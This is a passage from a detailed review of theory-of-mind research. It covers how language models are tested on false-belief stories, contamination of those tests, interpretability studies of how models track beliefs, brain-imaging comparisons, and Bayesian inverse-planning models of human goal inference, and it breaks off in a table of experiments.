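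The program then looks for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It builds each story three actions at a time, tests the model on the unfinished versions, and gives priority to those with the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the model's accuracy on the questions about the partial story s. The second term, h(s), is lower when the story is more likely to end up with the features the researchers want, such as three characters and two rooms. This is a version of A* search, a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a large number of possibilities. Here, the "cost" of a story is how many questions the model answers correctly.

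Sclar and colleagues ran the search with 18 sets of permitted actions. GPT-4o's lowest score was 9%, on stories in which objects move between containers and between rooms. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0% on stories in which objects move between containers and some characters watch secretly or fail to notice. People usually quote these two figures, but GPT-4o scored as high as 77% on the other sets.

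The program selected stories on which the model made mistakes, so none of these scores is an average over ordinary stories. This procedure will make even a fairly good model look bad. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, its errors are random, and each story has five questions. If a tester gives it 50 stories and keeps only the worst result, there is about a 95% chance that the model got no more than two of that story's five questions right. ExploreToM evaluated up to 50 partial stories in each search and also built new stories out of the hard ones.

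The stories were hard for other models too, so the failures were not just due to chance. On random samples of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o scored 61% on stories selected to be hard for GPT-4o itself, 68% on those selected to be hard for Llama and 74% on those selected to be hard for Mixtral. These samples include second-order questions, which the search was not designed to make difficult. The scores are a better measure than the 9% of how GPT-4o handles complicated stories, though the samples still come from a collection of hard cases.

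Many of the errors also have little to do with reasoning about minds. About half of the questions have the same answer for every character, so answering them only requires keeping track of the facts. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions whose answer depends on the character. A model that loses track of where an object is cannot reliably answer questions about who knows its location. The low scores therefore show that GPT-4o could not reliably follow long sequences of events, but they are weaker evidence about whether it understood false belief.

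### Testing skills separately

Two benchmarks from 2026 test more precisely where models fail. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task, some adapted and some new. The best models, including GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored above 80% overall. Most models did well on emotions, desires and figurative language. They did worst on perception tasks, which require working out what someone else can see from where they are. The median score on these was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so something in the wrong answers must have led models to choose them.

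GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about why people hide their emotions, but only 62% on the See-Know task, which tests whether a model connects what people have seen with what they know. Children learn to connect seeing with knowing before they understand why people hide their emotions. Tong and colleagues take this difference as a sign that models have picked up patterns in language about people without the grounding in perception that children have.

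Their method may exaggerate the weakness, because they told the models to answer with only a letter and no reasoning. De Haan and colleagues' results suggest that Claude, at least, would have done better on some of these questions with reasoning. GPT-5.1 may also have had an advantage over the other models, since it generated most of the items, which people then checked and corrected.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asks models to list each character's beliefs instead of answering one question. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box but be wrong about where Bob thinks *Alice* believes the ball is. Asking only where Bob will look would miss this error.

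In the first stage, a model reads a story and lists the relevant beliefs of each character. The highest score was 61.6% on F1, a measure that penalises both missing beliefs and wrongly added ones. In the second stage, the model receives a list of beliefs and labels each one, for example as true or false, private or shared. The highest accuracy was 86%. Models had particular trouble identifying who had access to which information.

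The first figure looks low partly because there is no single correct list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists for all 895 stories, after Bawatneh and colleagues had compared several models with human annotations of 21 other stories. A model could lose points just for listing different beliefs from those in the reference list. The models' difficulty with access to information is more informative, because it appears in both stages and matches the results on See-Know questions and on the flower stories. All of these require the models to work out what a person knows from what that person could see or hear.

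### The newest models, and the tests they may have read

Published tests lag behind model releases. The most recent models tested are GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4-Flash, which *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) included in an October comparison on 11,117 questions from nine existing benchmarks. There seem to be no published results yet for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also from October, mainly examines whether models act on the beliefs they infer, which is a separate question.

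GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 70.9% in Chung and colleagues' comparison, slightly below the 71.6% of a version of GPT-3.5 from 2023. Models have probably improved over those three years despite the similar scores, since GPT-3.5 fell far behind GPT-4 on Kosinski's controls and the newer models handle Ullman's alterations very differently. Chung and colleagues asked only for an option's label and scored every question by exact match, so their comparison is a poor guide to what the newest models can do when they reason at length.

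The benchmarks in that comparison were already public, so developers may have trained a model on the test, a problem known as contamination. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the classic stories are widely available online with their answers. Papers that criticise the tests also put their altered versions online. A newer model might therefore pass Ullman's alterations because its training data included them.

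De Haan and colleagues' new stories only partly solve this problem, since they keep Ullman's plots and many of his phrases. But their results count against simple memorisation. Ullman published the transparent containers and the object *on* the box in the same paper as his other alterations, with the answers he expected. If the models had learned the answers from that paper, they should have got those two right too. Claude's remark about a "classic false belief task" suggests that the older and far more common story had the stronger influence, so contamination can cause wrong answers as well as right ones.

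ExploreToM avoids the problem at first, because it can produce new stories whenever a researcher needs them. Its results also show how much a model can gain from training on stories that merely resemble a test. Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 80,000 questions and answers from ExploreToM. The model's score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, a set of Sally-Anne stories, and from 30% to 59% on HiToM. It gained only 6 points on BigToM, whose stories are less like the training data, and stayed near zero on FANToM, which uses long conversations. Sclar and colleagues attribute the FANToM result to length, because they trained the model only on short texts.

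The trained model also handled stories with more characters and longer plots than those in its training data, so it had learned more than a list of answers. But the training helped most with stories about people who enter rooms, leave them and move things. Sclar and colleagues have put the program and its stories online, where developers can use them for training. A newer model's high score on ToMi may therefore reflect similar training, even if the model has never seen a ToMi question.

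## Whether models reach the answer as people do

If training on similar stories can raise a model's score, the score alone is weak evidence of how the model reaches its answers. Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from confusing behaviour matching (whether a model gives the same answers as people) with computation matching (whether it reaches those answers by the same kind of process).

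They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which researchers put a red dot on a child's forehead and show the child a mirror. If the child touches their own forehead, the researchers conclude that the child recognises the reflection. Suppose an engineer builds a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is invalid for children. Kosinski's dilemma, that either the models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people, leaves out the possibility that the tests measure it in people but not in models.

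According to Hu and colleagues, someone who says that a language model has theory of mind may mean any of three things, each more demanding than the last:

- its answers match people's;
- it also computes those answers as people do;
- the computation they share uses a model of how mental states cause actions, run backwards.

Most of the optimists' evidence supports claims about how well models answer, while sceptics designed their altered stories to test how models reach their answers. Kosinski could therefore be right that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds on his tasks even if, as sceptics argue, it didn't use a child's method. But altered stories also measure only behaviour, so they are indirect evidence about the process. Researchers can study the process more directly in open models, because they can read and change any number inside the model while it runs.

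### Reading and changing a model's activations

Current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token of a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revise that list in dozens of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then uses the activations at the last token to predict the next word.

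To probe a model, researchers train a simple classifier to predict a fact about a story from the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds on new stories, the activations contain that information, although the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. Researchers run the model on two stories that differ in one respect, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.

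Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed the attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small open model, using stories from BigToM. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The model read the story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." The researchers used one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether Noor would think so.

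Many heads contained enough information to tell whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. Whether Noor believes the statement depends both on what it says and on whether she saw the swap, so these heads must carry some combination of the two.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the model by adding numbers to the heads' output to push it in a chosen direction. They chose the direction that the probes linked to a false statement that the character believes. The table shows how often each model answered correctly before and after steering.

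| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief controls | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74% | 63% | 38% |

Pushing the heads in random directions had almost no effect, so the activations that Zhu and colleagues found do influence the answers. Steering also made Mistral better at telling the two kinds of story apart, but DeepSeek got both versions of a story right about as often as before. For DeepSeek, then, steering mainly made it more likely to treat characters as mistaken, much as extra reasoning effort did for o3-mini.

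### How a model looks up a belief

Probing shows what information a model has but not how the model puts it to use. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in larger models, chiefly Meta's Llama-3-70B. In a story of the kind they used, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. They found that the model answers as follows:

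1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. It copies the marks of the character and the container to the drink's token. The activations at "coffee" now record that this drink goes with the second character and the second container.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their marks reach the last token. Attention heads look back for the drink that has the same pair of marks and retrieve that drink's own mark, "second drink".
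4. Other heads use this mark to look back again and retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of the last two steps a lookback. They compare it to a pointer in a computer program, which stores the address of a piece of information instead of the information itself. They say models learn to do this because the story comes before the question, so a model can save computation by labelling information it might need and fetching it later.

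The best evidence that the last two steps are separate comes from a patching experiment. In the original story, the first drink is beer and the right answer is "coffee". A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the original. When they copied activations from the late layers, the model answered "tea", so those activations already contained the word. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. These activations evidently represented "first drink", which the model then applied to the original story. The result was consistent across 80 examples.

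If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses another lookback. It marks the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses the mark to fetch information about the person being watched. The model can then include the coffee in Bob's beliefs. Prakash and colleagues are less certain about exactly what this lookback fetches.

This procedure works for different names and drinks, so the model is not just reproducing a memorised story. However, Prakash and colleagues analysed only examples that the model answered correctly, so they have not explained its failures. In their main stories, characters are either informed or ignorant but never hold false beliefs, although the researchers report that the mechanism also operates in BigToM, which includes false beliefs. The stories also state who can see whom, whereas GPT-4 and later models had most trouble when they had to infer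 this from the scene.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found a similar division of work in smaller models, in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*. They gave the models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that one set of activations holds a colour, whether the question is about Anna's belief or about the cup. A different set, at the end of the question, selects which of the two colours to report. When they removed the belief-selecting part from OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero, and it tended to name the real colour.

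These models can also derive a belief from what a character saw. If Carol saw Anna paint the cup blue but did not see Ben paint it red, she should think it is blue. Changing which painter she saw changed the answer of Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, in 99% of cases. Steele and colleagues note that their texts test only who believes what, not how anyone will act on those beliefs. In a companion paper, they report that the same arrangement handles fictional and counterfactual statements, which suggests that it may not be specific to minds.

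### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested that possibility directly in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They wrote matched prompts about beliefs, photographs and computer code. In each prompt, something represents a situation that then changes, and the representation is either out of date or up to date.

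| Prompt | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck and drives away. Bob then moves it to another street. | Alice watches Bob move the truck, then drives away. |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it. | Someone photographs the truck after Bob moves it. |
| Python code | `b = a.copy()`, and then `a` changes | `b = a`, and then `a` changes |

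In the Python programs, `a` is a list. The command `a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps the old values when `a` changes, while `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so any change to `a` also appears in `b`. The model must say where Alice would go to find the truck, where the photograph shows it, or what `b` contains. If a model has mechanisms specifically for reasoning about minds, the question about Alice should engage parts of the model that the other two questions don't.

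Sahin and colleagues mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads. For each head, they copied its output from one prompt into another and calculated a score:

score = [L(predicted) − L(original)] after patching − [L(predicted) − L(original)] before patching

L is a word's logit, the raw number from which the model computes that word's probability. The original answer is the correct answer to the prompt that receives the patch. The predicted answer is the one the model should give if the head carries the information in question. A positive score means the head pushed the model towards the predicted answer.

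Sahin and colleagues used three sets of prompt pairs. In the first set, the prompts differed only in whether the representation was out of date, and the researchers swapped the streets so that both prompts had the same right answer. Patching a head that carried only the name of the street would therefore change nothing, while patching one that carried the information "out of date" should make the model name the other street. In the second set, the prompts differed only in the right answer, and in the third they differed in both respects.

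The heads that respond to whether a belief is out of date are mostly in layers 29 to 35. Sahin and colleagues call them divergence heads, because they detect that a representation has diverged from the world. The heads that retrieve the answer are mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two groups shared only five heads in the belief task and one in each of the other tasks.

The two groups also combine almost additively, so when both things changed at once, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two separate comparisons. Across all the heads, this sum had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the two effects alone. In Google's Gemma-2-27B, the correlation for the sum was 0.99. These figures depend mainly on the small minority of heads that produce most of the large effects.

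Mostly the same heads detected divergence in all three tasks. The heads' effects had a correlation of 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks, and 0.87 between the belief and code tasks. Sahin and colleagues then steered 22 of the divergence heads, using directions calculated from one task to change the answers in another. The table gives the size of each change as a percentage of the change produced by the task's own direction.

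| Source of the direction | Effect on belief prompts | Effect on photograph prompts | Effect on code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The direction from photographs moved the model's answers about Alice slightly more than the direction from beliefs did. The direction from Python code, which contains no characters or scenes, had three-quarters of the effect. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker, so the mechanism is not identical in all three. Shuffling the directions among the heads removed nearly all the effect.

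In a further experiment, Sahin and colleagues found that the divergence signal influences what the retrieval heads attend to. When Alice's belief was out of date, these heads attended mainly to the old street's name. Removing the signal made them attend more to the current one. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the signal determines whether the model uses the old value or the new one, and that a lookback like those Prakash and colleagues found then retrieves that value.

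These results make it very unlikely that the models answer only by recalling the Sally-Anne story, since a memorised story would not explain why the same heads matter for Python lists. They suggest instead that the models check whether a belief is still current, as they would for any other record. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that a very abstract template could produce the same pattern, because all their prompts have the same simple structure. They tested two models on three story templates (about a food truck, dyed hair and a library book) and one Python template. Each prompt involves a single change and two possible answers, and none asks about beliefs about beliefs. Because each story contains only one belief, the signal also did not have to specify whose belief was out of date. The researchers found no part of the model that handles only beliefs, but their method may have missed one.

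### Beliefs and photographs in the human brain

People seem to treat beliefs and pictures differently. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* (Dufour, Redcay and colleagues, 2013) combined brain scans from 462 adults who read or heard stories about each. In one belief story, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping, and her sister borrows them and later leaves them under the bed. In one picture story, an artist paints a wooded river bank that a dam later floods. Several regions were more active during the belief stories, including the temporo-parietal junction, an area towards the back of each side of the brain. Researchers still use this comparison to locate the regions involved in theory of mind, as in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (2026).

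The meaning of the extra activity is in doubt for several reasons. One is that a nearby region responds when something appears in an unexpected place, and an earlier study by Mitchell found that the two responses overlapped, so the region might redirect attention in general. In *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) scanned 21 people at higher resolution and found that the centres of the two responses were 6 to 10 millimetres apart and that only a few per cent of the active area responded to both. This is good evidence for two neighbouring regions, which Mitchell's coarser scans could hardly have separated.

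The comparison with photographs may also fail to isolate theory of mind. An old picture of an ice cream van beside a pond correctly shows where the van was, whereas somebody who thinks the van is still there is wrong about the present. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* stresses that the false-belief story involves two conflicting perspectives on the same thing. The extra activity might come from this conflict, whether or not a mind is involved. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* describes research linking the temporo-parietal junction to both mental and non-mental perspectives. Sahin and colleagues also cite a 2011 paper by Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta on whether the comparison tests theory of mind or working memory.

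Dufour and colleagues found no difference in activity in these regions between the 462 adults and 31 autistic adults, although the autistic participants had shown difficulties with theory of mind in earlier experiments on moral judgment. People can therefore show typical activity in these regions and still have difficulty with theory of mind.

The contrast with language models is also weakened because the brain studies and the language-model study were designed to detect different things. The brain studies subtract the activity during photograph stories from the activity during belief stories, which removes whatever the two have in common. People might therefore use a general mechanism for spotting outdated information as well as a specialised one for minds. Sahin and colleagues looked for what the tasks share, so their method could have missed something specific to beliefs. Children's behaviour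 is better evidence for a specialised component in people, since older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the false-belief test.

### How far the statistics of language go

Models learned whatever mechanism they use from text, so their answers are also evidence about how much people could learn from language. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models on 192 short passages. In each passage, one character moves an object while another is present or absent. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared each model's probabilities for the old and new locations. In an earlier experiment, 613 people had each completed one of these passages.

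The answers of 14 of the 41 models differed reliably depending on whether the character had seen the move. The average model chose the right location 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model was right 74.5% of the time, and people were right 82.7% of the time.

Trott and colleagues then tried to predict people's answers from each model's probabilities. Adding information about whether the character had seen the move improved the predictions for all 41 models, so the statistics of language, as these models had learned them, could not fully account for the human answers.

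They did account for a smaller, previously unreported effect in people, who were more likely to name the old location when the sentence was about where John "thinks" the book is than when it was about where he "looks for" it. The models tended to do the same, and the size of the human effect was near the middle of their range. This is probably because writers often use "thinks" when a belief may be wrong. A reader can learn this from how people use the word, whereas the main task requires keeping track of who saw what.

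The study excluded the most advanced commercial models, so the shortfall may not apply to them. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, and the best model trailed people by roughly the same amount, so a larger model trained on text alone might close the gap. But these models were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so even if a model matched people, that would not show that children learn in the same way.

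### Running a model of the agent backwards

The studies of activations show that rote recall can't fully explain the models' success, at least on simple stories. They do not show that any model has a general account of how beliefs, desires and costs produce actions, or that it can use such an account to infer mental states from actions, as inverse planning requires. Lookbacks and divergence heads keep track of what someone has or hasn't seen, which BToM handles with its terms for perception and belief updating. The stories in these experiments leave little to infer about the characters' desires or the costs of their actions.

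Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, looked for such an account in a model's answers. One of the researchers, Jara-Ettinger, helped to develop BToM. They tested whether GPT-4o reasoned about people consistently, even if it did so incorrectly. In their first set of problems, Jason stands next to a box, about 50 steps from a basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to say which container he would open for each of the 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and preferences.

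GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model that took beliefs, desires and costs into account. This looks like evidence of a theory, but the nearby box was the right answer in 85% of cases. Muchovej and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of problems with the same logical structure, in which Jason has beliefs about film genres instead of fruit and chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. A single abstract theory should give matching answers in both settings, but the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings was only 0.48. When GPT-4o had to infer mental states from Jason's choice, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires.

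A weakness of this comparison is that walking 50 steps and waiting for a later film may not be equally inconvenient, so somebody with a consistent theory of mind might expect Jason to cross the room but not to wait. Muchovej and colleagues did not give the problems to people, who might also answer the two sets differently.

Their other test avoids the problem of unequal costs because it compares GPT-4o's answers within the same setting. They used Bayes' rule to invert its predictions of what Jason would do, then compared the results with the beliefs and desires that GPT-4o inferred when asked directly. The two did not match well in either setting. GPT-4o also often failed an easier version of the test, which did not assume Bayesian reasoning and required only that the mental states it inferred lead it to predict the action it had been explaining.

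This is the most direct evidence here against the third of Hu and colleagues' claims, because a system that used one causal model in both directions should at least give consistent answers. But it comes from a single model, tested in November 2024 without the extended reasoning that has since improved performance on many altered stories. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to have the same problem, but they leave open whether later ones could develop a consistent theory.

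## Whether people really compute this way

Muchovej and colleagues did not give their consistency tests to people. The evidence that people infer mental states by working backwards through a model of the mind comes mostly from experiments in which people's answers resemble those of a Bayesian model. This is what Hu and colleagues call behaviour matching, and sceptics find the same kind of evidence insufficient when it comes from language models. Critics also doubt that anyone could do the calculation as quickly as people respond.

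### More explanations than anyone could check

Using Bayes' rule means comparing every possible explanation, and the number of explanations grows quickly. If someone pursues ten goals at once and each could be any of five things, there are nearly ten million combinations. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014) proved that finding the most probable combination is in general NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve all large cases in a reasonable time. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) illustrates the problem with a program that needs 2ⁿ steps for an input of size n. At 100,000 steps a second, an input of size 20 would take about ten seconds and one of size 50 would take 357 years.

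Supporters of Bayesian models often reply that the brain only approximates the right answer. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, agree that it probably does, but point out that approximation doesn't remove the intractability. Finding an explanation almost as probable as the best one is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability exceeds some fixed threshold. When an approximate method runs fast, it is because the cases it was given are easy. A theory of how people infer goals therefore has to explain what makes their cases easy.

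Blokpoel and colleagues proved that the calculation becomes feasible if the person pursues few goals at a time and the observer considers few candidates for each. It is also feasible if there are few candidates and one explanation is much more probable than the others. Limiting how many actions the observer sees, or how many the person could take, does not make it feasible, even when combined with one of the limits on goals.

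The mazes had three possible destinations and the food-truck study had three trucks, both well within the feasible range. The proofs don't contradict these experiments' results, but they show that the model cannot be scaled up to everyday life unless something first reduces the number of candidate goals. The philosopher Zawidzki has suggested that imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike and therefore easier to understand. Zeppi and Blokpoel reply that norms might make behaviour less ambiguous, but that people who share all their possible goals may still have a vast number of them.

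### Plans that fail

The observer also has to work out how somebody would pursue each goal. With the softmax choice rule, the observer must find the best route to every candidate goal in advance to judge how far the person departs from it. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) consider this implausible as an account of human thinking and impractical for computers in all but the simplest settings.

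The softmax rule also models human error in an odd way. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) argues that most BToM models can explain a mistaken belief but treat nearly every other mistake as random noise in the choice of actions. Suppose someone in a maze uses their only key to open the door nearest to a gem, then finds a second locked door behind it. They made this mistake because they didn't think far enough ahead, not because they chose an action at random.

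Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model a person who works out part of a route, follows it, and plans again when the route runs out or something unexpected happens. How long the person searches before acting varies at random. The search is a randomised form of A*, the method that ExploreToM uses to look for hard stories. The probability of exploring state s next is

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / τ)

where f(s, g) is the estimated total cost of reaching goal g by way of s, and τ sets how random the search is. This has the same form as the softmax choice rule, but it puts the randomness in the planning instead of the action.

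Their program for the observer, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, works as follows:

1. It starts with several hypotheses for each goal, each of which pairs the goal with a partial plan.
2. After each move, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move.
3. It extends a hypothetical plan only when the person has reached the end of it or has departed from it.
4. When a few hypotheses have most of the weight, it discards unlikely ones and copies likely ones. It can also bring back a goal that it discarded too early.

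In a maze with three gems and several locked doors, the program took an average of 0.86 seconds per move. A Bayesian model with the softmax rule took 154 seconds and still did no better than guessing, because it had not finished working out the routes. In a much simpler setting, where a taxi carries a passenger, the softmax model was faster.

To compare both models with people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to help the softmax model by showing it the paths in advance. Eight people watched ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with the new program's and 0.51 with the softmax model's. On one path, the agent picked up a key and then turned back for another, which made sense only if it wanted the blue gem. People and the new program switched to the blue gem, but the softmax model still gave the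 yellow one a higher probability because it treats turning back as a fairly likely random error.

Eight people are too few to establish the size of this difference, but the path with the second key shows where it comes from. The program reduces the computation needed for planning but doesn't solve the problem of too many goals. It used ten hypotheses for each goal, and no setting had more than twenty goals, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the goals people might pursue are practically infinite.

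### Thinking of only a few possibilities

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) suggests how an observer might deal with so many possible goals. Features of the scene bring a few goals to mind, and the observer then uses inverse planning to test only those. In the paper's example, somebody is stacking lettered blocks to spell a word. When they put "i" on top of "n", the observer thinks of "pink" and considers whether later moves fit it, without going through the whole dictionary.

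The suggestions could come from experience. In amortised inference, a system learns from many past cases to guess likely answers immediately, instead of working each one out from scratch. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, tested a similar arrangement on a different problem, in which people guess a rule from examples. A language model proposes a few rules, and a Bayesian procedure weighs them against the examples. On 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, this system matched people's accuracy more closely with five proposals than an earlier program did searching up to 500,000.

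Two of their other results concern how people think as well as what they answer. In a game about coloured shapes, giving the system more computing power eventually made it less like people. In another task, people who had to remember three unrelated numbers relied more heavily on the first examples they had seen. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced this by reducing the number of rules the system kept track of from 70 to 20. A model that considers every possibility would not explain why distraction has this effect. These experiments were about numbers and shapes, though, so they show only that inferences about other people could work this way.

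This reply to the tractability problem changes the theory. If people consider only the goals that come to mind, they will be wrong whenever the true goal isn't among them, however well they weigh the others. Much of the explanation then depends on how goals come to mind, which the original theory left out.

### Doing without a theory of the other person

The rival accounts go further and replace the model of the other person's planning. In one of them, observers understand others by using their own minds as the model. *Sensorimotor Coarticulation in the Execution and Recognition of Intentional Actions* describes a computer version of this account for bodily movements. The program has a repertoire of actions it can perform itself, and it infers which of them best explains an observed movement. It also uses Bayesian inference, which illustrates Baker and colleagues' point that the same equations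 could describe either account.

An observer might also compare actions with familiar routines. According to *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, many, perhaps most, plan-recognition programs have used a library of stored plans. Somebody who fills a kettle and takes out a mug is probably making a hot drink, and an observer can infer this without calculating what else they might have done. A library is less useful for interpreting somebody's path through an unfamiliar maze.

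The rival to inverse planning with the most direct experimental support is the idea that people can see some social facts from how things move. Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, used 500 short animations in which two shapes move among objects and walls. They asked 308 people whether each interaction was friendly, neutral or adversarial. They then trained SocialGNN, a neural network with no representation of goals or beliefs, to predict the answers from visible features such as position, speed and which things were touching.

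SocialGNN predicted people's answers better than an inverse-planning model called SIMPLE on new animations of the same kind. On 100 animations with new layouts and new goals, SIMPLE did better, but it needed thousands of times as much computing power. Each model also explained part of the pattern in people's answers that the other did not.

SocialGNN had one advantage in the comparison, since it learned from people's answers to other animations and SIMPLE did not. SIMPLE did better in new situations, as one would expect from a model of how goals produce actions. Still, the results show that people could make this judgment largely from visible cues. They are weaker evidence about false beliefs, since two shapes can look friendly or hostile whatever either of them believes. MotionHeuristic's success with belief ratings in the food-truck study is another reason to think people may rely on such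 cues.

Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, looked for both processes in the brain. They scanned 25 adults watching the animations and checked whether pairs of animations that a model treats as similar also produce similar brain activity. They had predicted that SocialGNN would match activity in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in seeing interactions, and that SIMPLE would match activity in the temporo-parietal junction, which researchers associate with theory of mind. Instead, in both regions on the right side of the brain, each model explained some activity that the other did not.

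SocialGNN's match with brain activity peaked in the early to middle part of the ten-second animations, while SIMPLE's grew gradually. Viewers may therefore start with a quick visual impression and add inferences about goals later. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance in the temporo-parietal junction. Brain scans are also too slow to show whether each region does both kinds of processing or the two exchange results.

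Some of the researchers who developed BToM also favour combining cue-reading and inverse planning in one system. In *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, Gao, Baker and colleagues (2024) propose that the visual system searches a whole scene at once for movements that look goal-directed, and that a slower process then infers the intentions behind the selected movements.

### From mazes to shared burritos

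People rarely have to interpret a circle moving through a maze, as they do in standard experiments. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* that these experiments also don't require participants to think of what somebody could have done instead, as observers must in ordinary life. Either the researchers list the possible actions and code their features by hand, or a grid determines what the agent can do and how much effort each action takes.

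Chen and colleagues, who include Tenenbaum and Saxe, used short stories about two people. In one, a pair at a food truck have a single burrito. They can walk away without eating, fetch a knife and divide it, or take turns biting it. Most people would guess that a pair who take turns are close. Chen and colleagues explain this by adding a social cost, discomfort, to the usual physical effort. Their system has four steps:

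1. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, reads the story and suggests what else the pair might have done, usually two to four actions.
2. In separate queries, it rates how fully each action would achieve the pair's aim, how much effort it would take, and how far it would expose them to each other, for example through saliva.
3. A fixed formula combines the ratings into a utility for each action, treating the pair as one planner.
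4. The softmax rule turns the utilities into probabilities, and Bayes' rule works back from the action to whatever the reader was not told.

The formula is

U(a) = w₁ · desire · success(a) − w₂ · effort(a) − w₃ · risk(a) · (1 − intimacy)^γ

Desire and intimacy range from 0 to 1. The weights w₁ to w₃ set how much each part matters, and γ sets how discomfort falls as intimacy rises. Chen and colleagues fitted these numbers to participants' answers.

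In a simplified example of the formula's predictions, eating is worth 2 to the pair and walking away is worth 0. Biting the same burrito subtracts 2.7 for discomfort if they are colleagues and 0.3 if they are a couple, and the observer initially thinks the two are equally likely. If a knife is close by and fetching it subtracts only 0.2, seeing them bite the same burrito raises the probability that they are a couple to 87%. If fetching the knife subtracts 2, the probability rises to only 79%, because colleagues might also bite the burrito to avoid the walk. If they are also very hungry, so that eating is worth 4, the probability is 73%.

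The six experiments varied what readers knew and what they had to infer. Studies 1 and 2 were about food, and Study 3 was about other kinds of closeness, such as sharing a blanket or confiding the details of a breakup.

| Experiment | People | The story gives | Readers infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 481 | Relationship and effort | Desire |
| 1b | 237 | Relationship | Desire and effort |
| 2a | 239 | Desire and effort | Relationship |
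| 2b | 120 | Desire | Relationship and effort |
| 3a | 239 | Relationship | Desire and effort |
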